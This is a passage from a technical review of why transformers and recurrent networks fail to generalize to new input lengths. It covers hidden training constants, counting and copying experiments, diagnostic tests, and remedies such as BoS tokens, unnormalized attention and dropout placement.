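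Zavoral and colleagues suggest that the networks are able to continue and would do so if software blocked the tokens that end the answer. They did not test this, but Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) had done something similar. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* compared networks trained with and without an EOS token, with both kinds made to continue to the correct length. The networks trained without the token did much better. On a bracket-closing task, they worked on sequences ten times as long as those in training. On SCAN, a test that turns simple commands into sequences of actions, the improvement was 40%.

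Early stopping cannot explain this difference, because both kinds of network had to produce outputs of the correct length. Newman and colleagues found that learning to predict the EOS token had changed the networks' internal states. In some networks, these states were arranged by position in the sequence, although the task did not require it. In others, the states became stuck in one region once the EOS token was the most likely prediction. Blocking the token after training may therefore recover only part of the lost ability. But the bracket networks were recurrent, so the result may not fully apply to transformers.

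### Does practice at one length help at another?

If a network learns a separate solution for each length, training on examples of one length should not reduce how many examples of another length it needs. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* with more than 200,000 training runs. In their main task, a network adds a series of numbers modulo $m$, keeping only the remainder after division by $m$. They searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs learned the task.

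They defined a sharing factor for sequences of 2 to $L$ numbers:

$$\kappa=\frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L}N_n}{N_{\text{joint}}}$$

Here $N_n$ is the number of examples a network needs to learn length $n$ alone, and $N_{\text{joint}}$ is the number one network needs to learn all lengths together. If $\kappa$ is well above 1, examples of one length help with the others. A value near 1 suggests that the network learns each length separately, and a value below 1 means that the lengths interfere with each other.

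On sums of up to ten numbers modulo 5, transformers had a sharing factor of 0.28 when they wrote out the running totals after reading all the numbers, a format called chain of thought. A transformer needed about 30 examples to learn one length and about 1,100 to learn all nine. That is about 120 examples per length, four times as many as for one length alone. In the two other formats, where the network gives only the final sum or gives a running total at each number, the factor was about 1 or lower.

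Recurrent networks, which update one internal state at each step, had factors far above 1 in these two formats. An LSTM, a standard recurrent network, was tested giving a total at each number. It needed 70 to 95 examples for a single length of five or ten and 107 for all nine lengths, which implies a factor of about 6.

The training sets also differed in how they mixed lengths. The table gives the number of examples a transformer needed for sums modulo 5 with chain of thought.

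| Longest sequence | Only that length | All lengths, evenly mixed | All lengths, shortest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 numbers | 33 | 148 | 647 |
| 10 numbers | 30 | 1,100 | 2.4 million |
| 30 numbers | 34 | 1,700 | not learned |

A shortest-first set includes all available sequences of one length before it adds any of the next. There are 2,441,400 possible sequences of two to nine numbers, almost exactly the size of the set that the transformer needed to learn to add ten. It seems that the shorter sequences did not teach it to add ten numbers and that it had to see some sequences of that length. When the networks gave a running total at each number, the transformer again needed 2.4 million examples, while a recurrent network with a full transition matrix needed 26, about as many as there are pairs of numbers modulo 5.

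A transformer that learns a single length from 30 examples can use a shortcut. With chain of thought, the third running total requires the third number. If every sequence has the same length, that number is always the same distance back, so the network can build this distance into its attention, which it can't do when lengths vary. Ebrahimi and colleagues did not examine attention to see whether this happens. They measured the amount of data needed, and a factor below 1 could also arise because a network trained on mixed lengths must also determine how long each sequence is.

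The failures at new lengths fit the account, though. On sequences twice the longest training length, no transformer scored above 0.04 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Recurrent networks that output a running total at each number mostly scored 1.00. Transformers with rotary encodings showed similar sharing factors, as did transformers trained to combine permutations instead of adding numbers.

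### Copying over a distance that depends on length

Copying a string poses the same distance problem. If the copy follows an input of $n$ tokens, the distance between each token and its copy is $n$ plus a constant for the words between the two strings. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* that no one-layer transformer can copy all binary strings of up to five symbols if its positional encoding depends only on relative distance. Two layers with a rotary encoding are enough in principle, because the first can compute positions that the second uses to align the two strings.

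They looked for this alignment in a two-layer rotary model trained on strings of 1 to 100 symbols. Some first-layer attention went to the markers around the input string, whose fixed places in the prompt can serve as a reference for position. On a string longer than those in training, this pattern became patchy and then broke down after the copied position passed the training range. Other first-layer attention worked like an induction head and matched the recent context, but this matching goes wrong when the string repeats itself.

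Wen and colleagues conclude that the model uses a shortcut tied to the training lengths to locate its source. The attention maps alone are weak evidence for this, since they show single examples that the model got wrong. In one example, the last layer attended to some wrong tokens even though the string had 100 symbols, which is within the training range.

A change of positional encoding provides better evidence. Wen and colleagues gave each token a row number and a column number, with a new row after each line break. If the input and the copy are on separate lines, the distance between matching columns is the same at every length. A one-layer model with this encoding, trained on up to 100 symbols, copied perfectly at more than 1,000 times that length. They also pretrained language models with 1.4 billion parameters and fine-tuned them to copy strings of up to about 1,000 tokens:

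| Exact copies by string length | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding | 99.6% | 26.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rows and columns | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.0% | 61.8% |

Most of the failure at new lengths thus disappeared when the distance no longer depended on length.

In June 2026, Wen and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 and four other commercial models on strings well within their context windows. Accuracy fell as the strings grew, and they suggest that the models may have learned rules that work only for certain lengths. But the share of perfect copies falls with length even if a model is equally reliable at every token. A model with 99.9% accuracy per token would copy 88% of 128-token strings perfectly, but only 13% of 2,048-token strings. At a constant length of 1,000, the three models tested did worse on more repetitive strings, which suggests that the errors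 come from confusion between similar passages rather than from a learned length.

### Lengths that come from the prompt

A model can also take the length of its output from the prompt, and often should. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, studied how Llama-3.2-3B represents a task, such as writing a word in capitals, that it has to infer from five worked examples. In a prompt for one task, they replaced the model's internal vectors at the example tokens with average vectors from another task, then checked which task the model performed.

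Replacing the vector at a single position did not change the task in any of the 28 layers. Replacing the vectors at all the example outputs in layer 8 made the model write words in capitals in 94% of trials, although the prompt's examples repeated each word. Replacing only the vectors at the example inputs had no such effect. Transfer reached 50% in only 7 of the 56 pairs of tasks. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the model stores a template of the output and that the number of tokens in it is critical.

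The evidence for the second claim is weak. Vectors from a task that repeats a word took effect in 100% of trials when the prompt's examples repeated the word twice, and in none when they repeated it three or more times. But repeating a word twice appears to be the original task. If so, the model would have given the same answer without any intervention. Other results do not follow the token count. Transfer was 90% between "word word" and "word, word", which has an extra comma, and 0% between "5" and "five".

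Unequal counts may also disturb the method, because they shift the positions where the replacement vectors go. When Cheng and Zhang shuffled those positions, transfer from capitals to repetition fell from 95% to 55%.

Even if the model does store an output length, it legitimately infers that length from the examples in the prompt rather than carrying it over from training. Similarly, a model asked for a list of eight items could start a countdown at eight, lower it with each item and stop at zero. A probe might find a number for the remaining length in such a model, but it might also find one in a model that has only learned where its training outputs ended. Asking for twelve items instead would distinguish the two, because the countdown would start from twelve while the learned stopping point would not change.

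A single network can read the length from its input and also learn the training limit. The copying networks of Zavoral and colleagues stopped at the right point on inputs shorter than any in training, so they were reading the length from the input. On inputs longer than any in training, the same networks stopped near the training limit and left part of the string uncopied.

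## How can a hidden constant be told from other causes of failure?

A network that relies on a hidden constant loses accuracy when the constant changes, but other faults also reduce accuracy. The test may include positions or counts that never appeared in training. Attention may become diluted. The architecture may have no solution that works at every length, or a late layer may overwrite a correct answer from earlier layers. Experiments have found all of these faults, many of them in counting tasks, and each produces its own pattern of errors.

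### Positions that training never reached

Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, isolated the effect of new positions with a simple task, copying the token a fixed number of places before the last one. They trained one-layer networks with a single attention head on inputs of 8 to 16 tokens. When the target was the second-to-last token, a network with rotary positions scored 100% on 12-token inputs and 83% on 48-token inputs. A network with learned absolute positions scored 100% within the training range and about 7% beyond it, where guessing would give 5%.

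The collapse occurs because training never adjusts the vectors for the later positions. On a longer input, the head keeps attending to some position inside the training range. Stretching the trained position table over the longer input, or reusing its last entry, left accuracy at chance.

The rotary network's slower decline is a case of dilution. Its attention peaked at the correct distance in every run at every length, but the target's share shrank as the input grew longer. Singh and colleagues' fitted curve gives a share of about 0.87 at 16 tokens and 0.54 at 48.

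Untrained positions cause a sudden drop just past the longest training input, and dilution causes a gradual one. Neither should matter much when the input gets shorter or when only the number of brackets changes, but a hidden constant can cause errors in both cases.

A common remedy for untrained positions also works as a test. If training starts the position numbers at a random point, the network sees every position used in evaluation. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, tried this on automata, simple machines that read one symbol at a time and move between a finite number of states. One of them tracks parity, or whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Transformers were almost perfect on new strings of the training length, but their accuracy dropped sharply on longer ones. Shifting the positions in training and removing the positional encoding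 each raised accuracy on longer strings, but neither made it perfect, so untrained positions were only part of the problem.

### Counts that training never reached

Liu and colleagues suspected that their networks solved parity by counting, with attention adding up the 1s and the feed-forward network converting the total into "odd" or "even". An ordinary feed-forward network has to learn this conversion for each total, so it won't necessarily keep alternating between the two answers beyond the totals it has seen.

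One experiment tested this by changing the proportion of 1s. Each training string had 100 symbols, and each symbol had a one-half probability of being a 1, so the final total was nearly always between 35 and 65. A total of 80 would be six standard deviations above the mean. Accuracy fell as the proportion moved away from one half, and the errors occurred at totals that were rare or absent in training.

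This failure can appear at an unchanged length, so it is easy to mistake for reliance on a hidden constant. But it only affects unfamiliar counts, while a network that loses its reference tokens also gets small, familiar counts wrong.

Chang and Bisk went further by separating three things that are usually all new in a longer counting task: the positions, the number words and the count itself. In their running-count task, training examples had at most 50 occurrences of the tested letter, but random shifts ensured that all positions appeared in training. The table gives the best accuracy from five runs of four-layer networks on counts from 51 to 100, with the median in brackets.

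| Added to the training data | No encoding | Sine waves | Learned positions | Rotary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting the numbers up to 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Counting on from a given number | 46% (39%) | 49% (37%) | 52% (27%) | 99% (97%) |
| Counting another letter up to 100 | 100% (100%) | 72% (60%) | 69% (68%) | 100% (100%) |

Reciting taught the networks the order of the number words but did not improve their counting. In the second version, the input starts with a number such as 31 and the network counts on from there. In training, it gives answers up to 100 without counting more than 50 letters, so only the size of the count is new in the test. Most networks still failed on about half or more of the longer counts. Chang and Bisk conclude that the main obstacle is unseen counts rather than unseen words or positions. The rotary network is an exception, but it failed when the test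 strings were four times as long as the training strings.

The starting number is unlikely to have helped by acting as a beginning-of-sequence (BoS) token, because adding a real one to the reciting version left accuracy on the longer strings at 0%.

In another variant, the network must give the count modulo 10, so there are only ten possible answers, all seen in training. Without a BoS token, networks with no positional encoding and networks with rotary positions both scored about 12% even at the training length. With a BoS token, both scored 100% at that length, but on longer strings the four-layer versions scored only 9% with no positional encoding and 42% with rotary positions. These networks therefore had another fault, which became visible only once the BoS token supplied the missing reference.

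A quantity can serve as a reference only if it is constant for the token that computes the answer. Chang and Bisk's training strings had a fixed length, but their networks had a causal mask and answered at every token, so the number of visible tokens ranged from 1 to 50 and could not serve as a hidden constant.

### Tasks without a solution for every length

A network may also fail because no setting of its weights would work at all lengths. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (Han, Chai and Wang, 2026) works out when this happens for a single head that chooses its target by position alone, using a relative encoding whose score has one highest point. Such a head can apply its rule to longer inputs only if the target is at the same distance for nearly all the new positions and the encoding can give that distance the highest score. Finding the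 previous token meets the first condition, but copying the first half of a sequence into the second does not, because the distance to the target grows with the sequence.

ALiBi can fail the second condition even at the training length. Its score changes linearly with the position of the other token, so the highest score is always at either the current token or the first one. Han and colleagues prove that a head with such scores cannot single out the previous token in an input of three or more tokens.

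Yet the ALiBi network of Singh and colleagues found the previous token with about 97% accuracy. The proof leaves out what the tokens contain, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that content can provide a way around it. For example, a head could learn to give a low score to any token compared with itself, leaving the previous token with the highest score. This does not work for the token two places back, which ALiBi found with only 11–13% accuracy. An impossibility proof for one simplified head therefore does not show that a full network must fail.

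The reverse mistake is also possible. High accuracy in training does not prove that a general solution exists. Liu and colleagues show that, if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, then for some automata no transformer with a fixed number of layers and reasonable width and precision can work at every length. Their best trained networks still exceeded 99% accuracy on such automata with sequences of 100 symbols.

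Comparing training runs helps distinguish reliance on a hidden constant from a limit of the architecture. An architectural limit affects every run, whatever the training data, but reliance on a constant can vary between runs, as it did in contextual counting, where a few networks passed the tests that others failed. If even one run succeeds at the new length, the architecture can handle the task at that length.

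### Faults in the output step

A large language model may miscount for reasons unrelated to its attention over the counted items. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five models how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples separated by spaces. Llama-3.2-3B always answered 14. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B always answered 8, while the two larger Qwen2.5 models answered correctly.

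The spread of attention over the list was about the same in the models that failed and those that succeeded. This makes a general collapse of attention unlikely, although an average over many heads could hide a fault in one. Venkatesh then read off the number the model would produce if each layer were the last. In the 3B Llama model, the highest-scoring number was 10 before the feed-forward part of layer 26 and 14 after it. Replacing that part's output with its average over lists of different words changed the answer to 11, so this layer contributes to the error but does not cause all of it.

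In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues gave seven models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items to count. With common words, Qwen2.5-32B was right on 100% of 10-item lists, 5% of 11-item lists, 75% of 12, 25% of 13, 85% of 14 and none of 15. For 11 items it tended to answer 12. Dilution should lower accuracy steadily, not just at odd lengths, and a constant-ratio error would affect even lengths too. All seven models also did better on random strings than on common words, although the strings had about four times as many tokens per item. When three of the models had to write out the list before answering, their accuracy rose to at least 97%.

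In both studies, probes trained on the models' internal vectors could usually recover the right count even when the model's answer was wrong. In Ait Hou and colleagues' tests, the probes succeeded on 85–96% of the wrong answers, compared with about 7% after shuffling the labels. But each "apple" is one token, and so are the common words in the examples they print, so longer lists also made longer prompts, and a probe could have read the prompt's length instead of a count. Adding varying amounts of filler to the prompts would separate the two.

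The same error can also have different causes in different models. Gemma 2 27B shares Qwen's weakness at odd lengths. Reversing and halving the output of one late feed-forward layer corrected 20–25% of these errors in two Qwen models, but only about 5% in Gemma.

### Changing one count at a time

Since all these faults can lower accuracy as inputs get longer, a drop at new lengths is not by itself evidence of a hidden constant. A more informative test keeps the correct answer the same and changes the possible references separately:

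1. Choose inputs that the network answers correctly, with counts well inside the training range, and use several training runs.
2. Vary the total length, the number of delimiters and the number of filler tokens one at a time.
3. Make the inputs shorter as well as longer.
4. Add or remove the suspected bias tokens without changing the correct answer.
5. Compare the size and direction of each error with the ratio of the reference's training count to its test count.

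Suppose a network has learned contextual counting on inputs of 512 tokens with four regions, and the first region of a test input contains 12 ones. The digits and regions change only after that region, so the correct answer is always 12. The table shows the network's predicted output for each of the four possible references, calculated from the ratio. The predictions assume that training included counts up to at least 24.

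| Cause | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 3 regions | 6 regions | Half the zeros turned into ones | Second BoS token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets as reference | 12 | 12 | 16 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Zeros as reference | 24 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| All tokens as reference | 24 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| BoS token as reference | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Dilution | about 12 | drifts | 12 | 12 | about 12 | 12 |
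| Untrained positions | 12 | erratic | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The second BoS token is a useful control because even a network that has learned the general solution should then return half the correct count. The dilution row is the least certain because the direction of the drift depends on which tokens gain weight. Weights tuned to one length can also do badly on shorter inputs, as the image generators did on small pictures, so an error at 256 tokens must also be the right size to indicate a hidden constant.

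Repeating the test over a range of true counts makes the causes easier to tell apart. With three regions, a model that relies on the closing brackets gives answers that rise with the true count at a slope of 4/3, while a late layer that always writes the same number gives a flat line. If the only problem is unfamiliar counts, the answers should be correct up to the largest training count and wrong after it.

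A network may also combine references. Suppose the BoS token provides half of the reference weight and the four brackets provide the other half, with matching value vectors. Removing one bracket then leaves seven eighths of the total, and the network returns about 13.7 instead of 12 or 16. The slope indicates how strongly the network relies on the brackets.

Removing tokens can also disrupt a network because the input looks unfamiliar. To check for this, one can restore the missing weight by adding $\ln(4/3)\approx0.29$ to the attention scores of the three remaining brackets, which gives them the combined weight of four. If the brackets are the reference, the answer should return from 16 to 12.

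### Partial tests in language models

The apple experiment shows why the size of the error matters. Putting commas, line breaks or vertical bars between the ten items changed the 3B Llama model's answer from 14 to the correct 10. Without these delimiters, layer 26 wrote 14 for lists of 10, 11 and 12 items alike, whereas a constant-ratio error would give 14, 15.4 and 16.8. This counts against the explanation that the delimiters supplied a missing reference.

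The delimiters more likely changed the format that triggers the wrong answer. They did not help the 1B Llama model, although it counted ten repeated 0s or 1s correctly without them. Venkatesh reports conflicting results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, stating both that commas corrected the answer and that no delimiter did.

Ait Hou and colleagues put about 760 tokens of neutral filler before the list, which made the prompt roughly 15 times as long. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on five-item lists fell only from 100% to 90%. If the model had estimated the count from the items' share of all the tokens in the prompt, it would have returned a fifteenth of the true count, or about zero. The result therefore rules out total prompt length as the model's main reference on these short lists. The researchers note that it does not rule out dilution among the items themselves, because the filler added no items to count.

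## What stops a model from relying on a training constant?

Ordinary training doesn't discourage a network from using a spurious constant, because relying on a quantity causes no errors while it stays fixed. The most direct remedy is to vary the quantity during training. Other remedies supply a better reference, change how attention normalises its weights, or regularise training.

### Varying the quantity in training

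A head that counts the ones in a region by comparing them with the closing brackets makes no errors as long as every input has four regions, as in Golkar and colleagues' training data. If training inputs had two to six regions equally often, the head would miscount a region with 12 ones on four out of five inputs, and gradient descent would push the network to compare the ones with something else.

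Variation in a training quantity stops a model from relying on it only if the variation is large enough to cause errors. After rounding, a count of 12 stays correct as long as the number of reference tokens is within about 4% of its usual value. The number of zeros in contextual counting typically varies by 4.4%, and some networks apparently relied on the zeros anyway.

Varying only the length would not have helped the networks that relied on brackets, because it changes the number of zeros and the total number of tokens but leaves four closing brackets in every input. A network trained this way could pass a test at length 300 and still fail when one region was removed. The quantities also have to vary independently. If longer inputs always had proportionally more regions, a network could infer the number of regions from the length and never be wrong in training.

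Variation can also remove one constant and leave the network with no other to use. In *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers*, Ouellette, Pfister and Jud (2023) trained a standard one-layer transformer to count coloured cells in grids of 1 to 36 cells. It failed even on grids of the sizes used in training. The inventory networks of Behrens and colleagues solved a similar task without a BoS token, but their strings always had ten tokens, so the fixed length could replace the constant that a BoS token would have supplied.

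Even when training on many lengths succeeds, transformers often need more examples to learn mixed lengths than to learn each length separately, and long inputs take a lot of compute to process.

Randomising position numbers imitates longer inputs with less compute than training on them. A random offset shifts every position equally, so two tokens in a 50-token input are still at most 49 places apart. Random gaps between position numbers also cover larger distances. Neither method changes the number of brackets in the input or the number of tokens that share the softmax. This is consistent with their mixed results. Random positions accounted for most of one image generator's improvement at larger sizes, but random shifts only partly repaired performance on parity.

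Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, trained transformers with learned absolute positions on inputs of varied lengths, up to 50 tokens, with random position offsets. They then tested the models on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. The task was to predict which symbols could come next in each of 17 simple formal languages. The models generalised in 13 of the languages and failed in the other four, so varying length and position is enough for some tasks but not for others.

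### Supplying a constant that is always present

A beginning-of-sequence (BoS) token gives the network a reference whose count does not depend on the data. But the network may not use it. One of the networks that Golkar and colleagues studied had a BoS token and used the closing brackets instead.

The two remedies therefore complement each other. If the length and the number of regions vary widely and independently, the BoS token is the only exact constant left, so training should favor using it in a network that needs a constant. This is a prediction from the ratio formula, not an experimental result.

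An explicit bias in attention could serve the same purpose as a BoS token. In small language models, for example, a learned key and value replaced the first token as the attention sink. Software can drop a BoS token from the stored context but not this bias. However, the bias requires changing the attention operation and training the model with that change.

For counting, the bias should have a nonzero value vector. If the value is zero, the bias only shortens the output vector, and a layer normalisation applied directly to that vector would remove the difference in length. If the value is nonzero and differs from those of the counted tokens, the direction of the output also changes with the count.

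Neither kind of constant helps the network read off counts larger than those in training, as Chang and Bisk showed with networks that count modulo 10.

### Counting without normalisation

Attention loses totals because it divides by the sum of the weights, so omitting that division should restore them. Ouellette and colleagues tested this on grids whose cells each have one of ten colours. For each cell, the network must output the number of cells that share its colour, or zero if the cell has the background colour. The training grids ranged from 1×1 to 6×6 cells.

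| Accuracy by grid size | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 | 12×12 | 20×20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax and layer normalisation | 32.5% | 25.1% | 25.4% | 27.4% | 30.8% |
| Neither | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Layer normalisation after attention only | 99.97% | 98.5% | 80.9% | 46.0% | 33.8% |
| Layer normalisation after the feed-forward part only | 97.5% | 75.5% | 40.5% | 28.0% | 34.1% |

Scores of around 30% are probably the minimum, because background cells always have the same answer. The network with neither operation was also perfect on grids of 100×100 cells. It gave each cell of the matching colour a weight of about 0.23 and the other cells a weight near zero. The weights therefore summed to about 0.23 times the count, and the next layer could divide by 0.23 to recover the count at any grid size. With softmax, the weights would sum to 1 for any count.

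The one-layer networks of Behrens and colleagues could count with softmax when the input contained a BoS token, so Ouellette and colleagues go too far in concluding that softmax makes this kind of parallel counting impossible. The grids in Ouellette and colleagues' experiment had no such token and varied in size, so the network had nothing constant to compare with. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of softmax, because the standard network also had layer normalisation and a different feed-forward part.

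Layer normalisation introduced its own training constant. It divides by the standard deviation of a vector's entries, so a network can preserve a count only by controlling that standard deviation. On 12×12 grids, predictions tended to be right when the standard deviation was close to 0.001 and wrong when it was higher.

The small constant that layer normalization adds to the variance may explain this. A common default is 0.00001. When an input's standard deviation is 0.001, its variance is only a tenth of that constant, so the network divides by nearly the same amount for all inputs with standard deviations this small or smaller. At 0.003, the variance and the constant are about equal, and the output is about 30% smaller than it would be without the constant.

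### How large do the weights have to be?

In *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) calculate what counting with softmax requires. Their model has one attention head and no feed-forward layers. It must count the spaces in a text of at most $L$ characters, which is followed by one boundary token. The model's count is the dot product of the head's output and a learned vector $w$, rounded to an integer.

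Their unnormalised version, linear attention, uses the raw scores as weights. Every space adds the same vector to the sum, so a suitable $w$ recovers the count exactly. The weights this requires do not depend on $L$.

With softmax, the result depends on how heavily the head weights the boundary token compared with a single space. Call this ratio $\gamma$. For $n$ spaces and $m$ other characters, a construction in the paper gives

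$$\hat y=\frac{\gamma\,n}{\gamma+n+m},\qquad n-\hat y=\frac{n(n+m)}{\gamma+n+m}$$

The error is largest when all $L$ characters are spaces. To keep it below one half, $\gamma$ has to exceed $2L^2-L$, which is 19,900 for 100 characters and about 2 million for 1,000. The model has to multiply the small share of the spaces by $\gamma$, a factor that the space vector and $w$ supply together. Each therefore needs a length of about $\sqrt\gamma$, or 141 for 100 characters and 1,414 for 1,000. Shaffy and colleagues prove that every solution of this kind needs vectors whose length grows at least in proportion to $L$.

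Beyond the intended range, this read-out makes only small errors. With $\gamma=20{,}000$, the model counts correctly up to 100 characters and returns 392 for a text of 400 spaces.

The effect of layer normalisation depends on its placement and on whether it has a learned scale. If it comes after attention and has a learned scale, the required vector length grows only as $L^{3/4}$, because the space vectors' contribution is squared in the divisor. A contribution one-tenth the size of the boundary token's enlarges the softmax divisor by 10% but the layer normalisation divisor by only 0.5%, so the output stays closer to a straight line. If normalisation comes before attention and has no learned scale, it limits the attention scores, and no weights work beyond a certain length. Layer normalisation therefore does not always cause the harm seen in the grid experiments.

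The model can also avoid large weights by giving every possible count its own score, as Golkar and colleagues' networks did. But it then needs a separate output vector for each count, and the gap between the top two scores shrinks as the range of counts grows. In trained networks with normalisation after attention, the smallest gap was about $10^{-3}$ for a range of 100 and $10^{-6}$ for a range of 1,000.

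Without division by the total weight, a layer's output is a sum with no upper limit, which is why the undivided in-context regression layer overestimated. Removing normalisation helps when the answer is a total but hurts when it is an average.

### Between an average and a sum

Yu and Ha (2026), in *What Softmax Throws Away*, propose a compromise called mass-aware attention. If $m_i$ is the exponential of token $i$'s score, after subtracting the highest score, the output is

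$$\text{output}=\frac{\sum_i m_i\,v_i}{\big(\sum_i m_i^{\,p}\big)^{1/p}}$$

With $p=1$, this is ordinary attention. Repeating the whole input $r$ times multiplies the numerator by $r$ and the denominator by $r^{1/p}$, so the output grows by a factor of $r^{1-1/p}$. With $p=1.1$, two identical cats in an image give a vector 1.065 times as long as one cat does, and a hundred give one 1.52 times as long. The change adds no parameters and needs no BoS token.

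Yu and Ha tested it mainly on networks that predict future links in a changing graph, such as who will contact whom. With $p=1.1$, prediction improved in 11 of 12 combinations of model and data set. Simple probes also recovered graph statistics from the internal vectors 4.49% more accurately on average. These tests measure whether information about repetition reaches the vectors, not whether a model stays correct when a training constant changes.

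The count signal is also weak. With $p=1.1$, going from 100 copies to 101 lengthens the vector by only 0.09%. A larger $p$ strengthens the signal but makes the vectors grow faster on longer inputs, so later layers receive vectors of sizes that did not occur in training.

A model can also encode the information without benefiting from it. In a model of events in space and time, a later layer normalisation removed it. In a document retrieval test, the vectors contained more information about whether supporting passages were missing, but the classifier that used them did not improve.

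### Regularisation and training time

Longer training can make a model worse at new lengths even while it improves at the training length. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) trained 400-million-parameter language models for 80,000 steps on texts of about 2,000 tokens. They measured performance at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens with RULER, a set of artificial long-text tasks.

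With weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, performance at the longer lengths peaked after about 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then declined. Without it, performance peaked at 44,000 steps with a 55% higher RULER score, but the score fell to almost half of its maximum by the end. The curves show the best of three runs for each setting, so the decline is not just due to an unlucky run.

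Dropout, which sets random entries of the internal vectors to zero during training, had the opposite effect if placed correctly. It enlarges the remaining entries to keep the average the same. In the usual design, normalisation follows dropout and divides by the size of the enlarged vector, so the next layer receives smaller average inputs in training than in use. For example, if dropout removes 30% of the entries of a part that contributes half of the vector's mean squared size, the average input is about 9% smaller in training.

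Applying dropout after normalisation removes this mismatch. The random zeros still increase the variance, so Vasylenko and colleagues also designed a variant, VPAD, that rescales and shifts the entries to correct for most of the increase.

They tested these options on SmolLM3, an open 3-billion-parameter model trained on texts of 4,096 tokens. They limited attention in its rotary-encoding layers to a window of 4,096 tokens and continued training at the same text length for about 1 billion tokens. The dropout rate in the table is 30%, and the last column shows how often the model found a sentence hidden in a very long text.

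| Continued training | RULER, 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K | Hidden sentence, 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With weight decay | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Without weight decay | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Dropout before normalisation | 76.1 | 22.5 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Dropout after normalisation | 74.1 | 50.6 | 40.2 | 25.5 | 100.0 |
| VPAD | 77.8 | 54.3 | 44.1 | 27.4 | 99.2 |

The changes that improved scores at new lengths lowered them by 6 to 9 points at the training length. The average over eight short-text benchmarks also fell, from 68.5 with weight decay to 65.7 with dropout after normalisation and 67.2 with VPAD. A dropout rate of 10% avoided the loss on short texts but helped much less beyond 8,000 tokens.

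These results disagree with an earlier study of integer addition, in which a dropout rate of 20% severely harmed length generalization. Vasylenko and colleagues attribute the disagreement to where dropout is placed, but their evidence is mixed. In the models trained from scratch, dropout before normalisation did worse on the hidden-sentence test than no dropout, but in SmolLM3 it did better than no dropout.

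Sharper attention does not explain the effect either. When Vasylenko and colleagues added learned, length-dependent attention scaling to a SmolLM3 model trained with VPAD on 8,000 tokens, its in-context learning score at about 512,000 tokens rose from 68.0 to 76.2. Since the scaling helped even with VPAD in place, the two methods evidently correct different faults.

None of this shows that dropout stops a network from using a spurious constant, since the experiments did not trace what the models relied on. Dropout could even favour the wrong reference, because it blanks out different entries in each token, so its noise partly averages out over 256 zeros but not over a single BoS token.

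The calculations of Shaffy and colleagues may help explain the harm from weight decay. They suggest that training may stop once the weights are just large enough for the training length, and weight decay would reinforce this limit. They call this a hypothesis for larger models because their proofs cover only one attention layer.

### States that training never explored

Recurrent models, which carry one internal state from token to token, show the same decline with longer training. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) trained a Mamba-2 model with 85 million parameters on 1,024-token texts. It failed on longer texts only after training on more than 7.5 times the data that a standard rule recommends for its size.

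According to the unexplored states hypothesis, recurrent models fail on texts longer than their training texts because they only learn to handle the states that occur during training. Every training text starts from a state of zeros, which acts as a training constant inside the model, and ends after a fixed number of steps. In one Mamba-2 model trained on 2,048-token texts, the standard deviation of the state was almost twice as large at token 8,192 as at token 2,048.

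To test the hypothesis, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu changed the starting state during 100 steps of further training, using Mamba-2 models of three sizes:

- Random noise slightly helped the model with 370 million parameters but not those with 780 million and 1.3 billion.
- Noise with the mean and variance of real final states helped the two smaller models but not the largest.
- The final state from an unrelated text made all three models work on texts of 32,000 tokens.
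- The final state from the preceding part of the same text worked about equally well.

An unrelated text gives the model no useful information about the next one, so exposure to realistic states helped, rather than practice with long texts. The method extended the working range from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens with 500 steps, about 0.1% of the original training. It applies the same remedy as varying the number of regions, but to a quantity inside the model.

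Transformers have no such state, so this method does not transfer to them directly. Dropout, however, helped both kinds of model. Vasylenko and colleagues applied dropout after normalisation in a Mamba-2 model trained on 2,048-token sequences, which raised its RULER score at 8,000 tokens from 9.6 to 18.0.

### What do the theoretical guarantees cover?

Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a transformer trained on short inputs must also be correct on longer ones. Their result applies to tasks that a single algorithm of a suitable kind can solve at all lengths. If a transformer with room for $n$ tokens gives the right output on every input of up to $n/2$ tokens, and its complexity is close to the lowest possible, then for large enough $n$ it is correct on all inputs of up to $n$ tokens. Complexity here includes the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the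 size of the weights and the amount of attention between distant positions.

The proof works by elimination. The limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some finite length. Once the training inputs reach the longest of these lengths, only correct algorithms remain.

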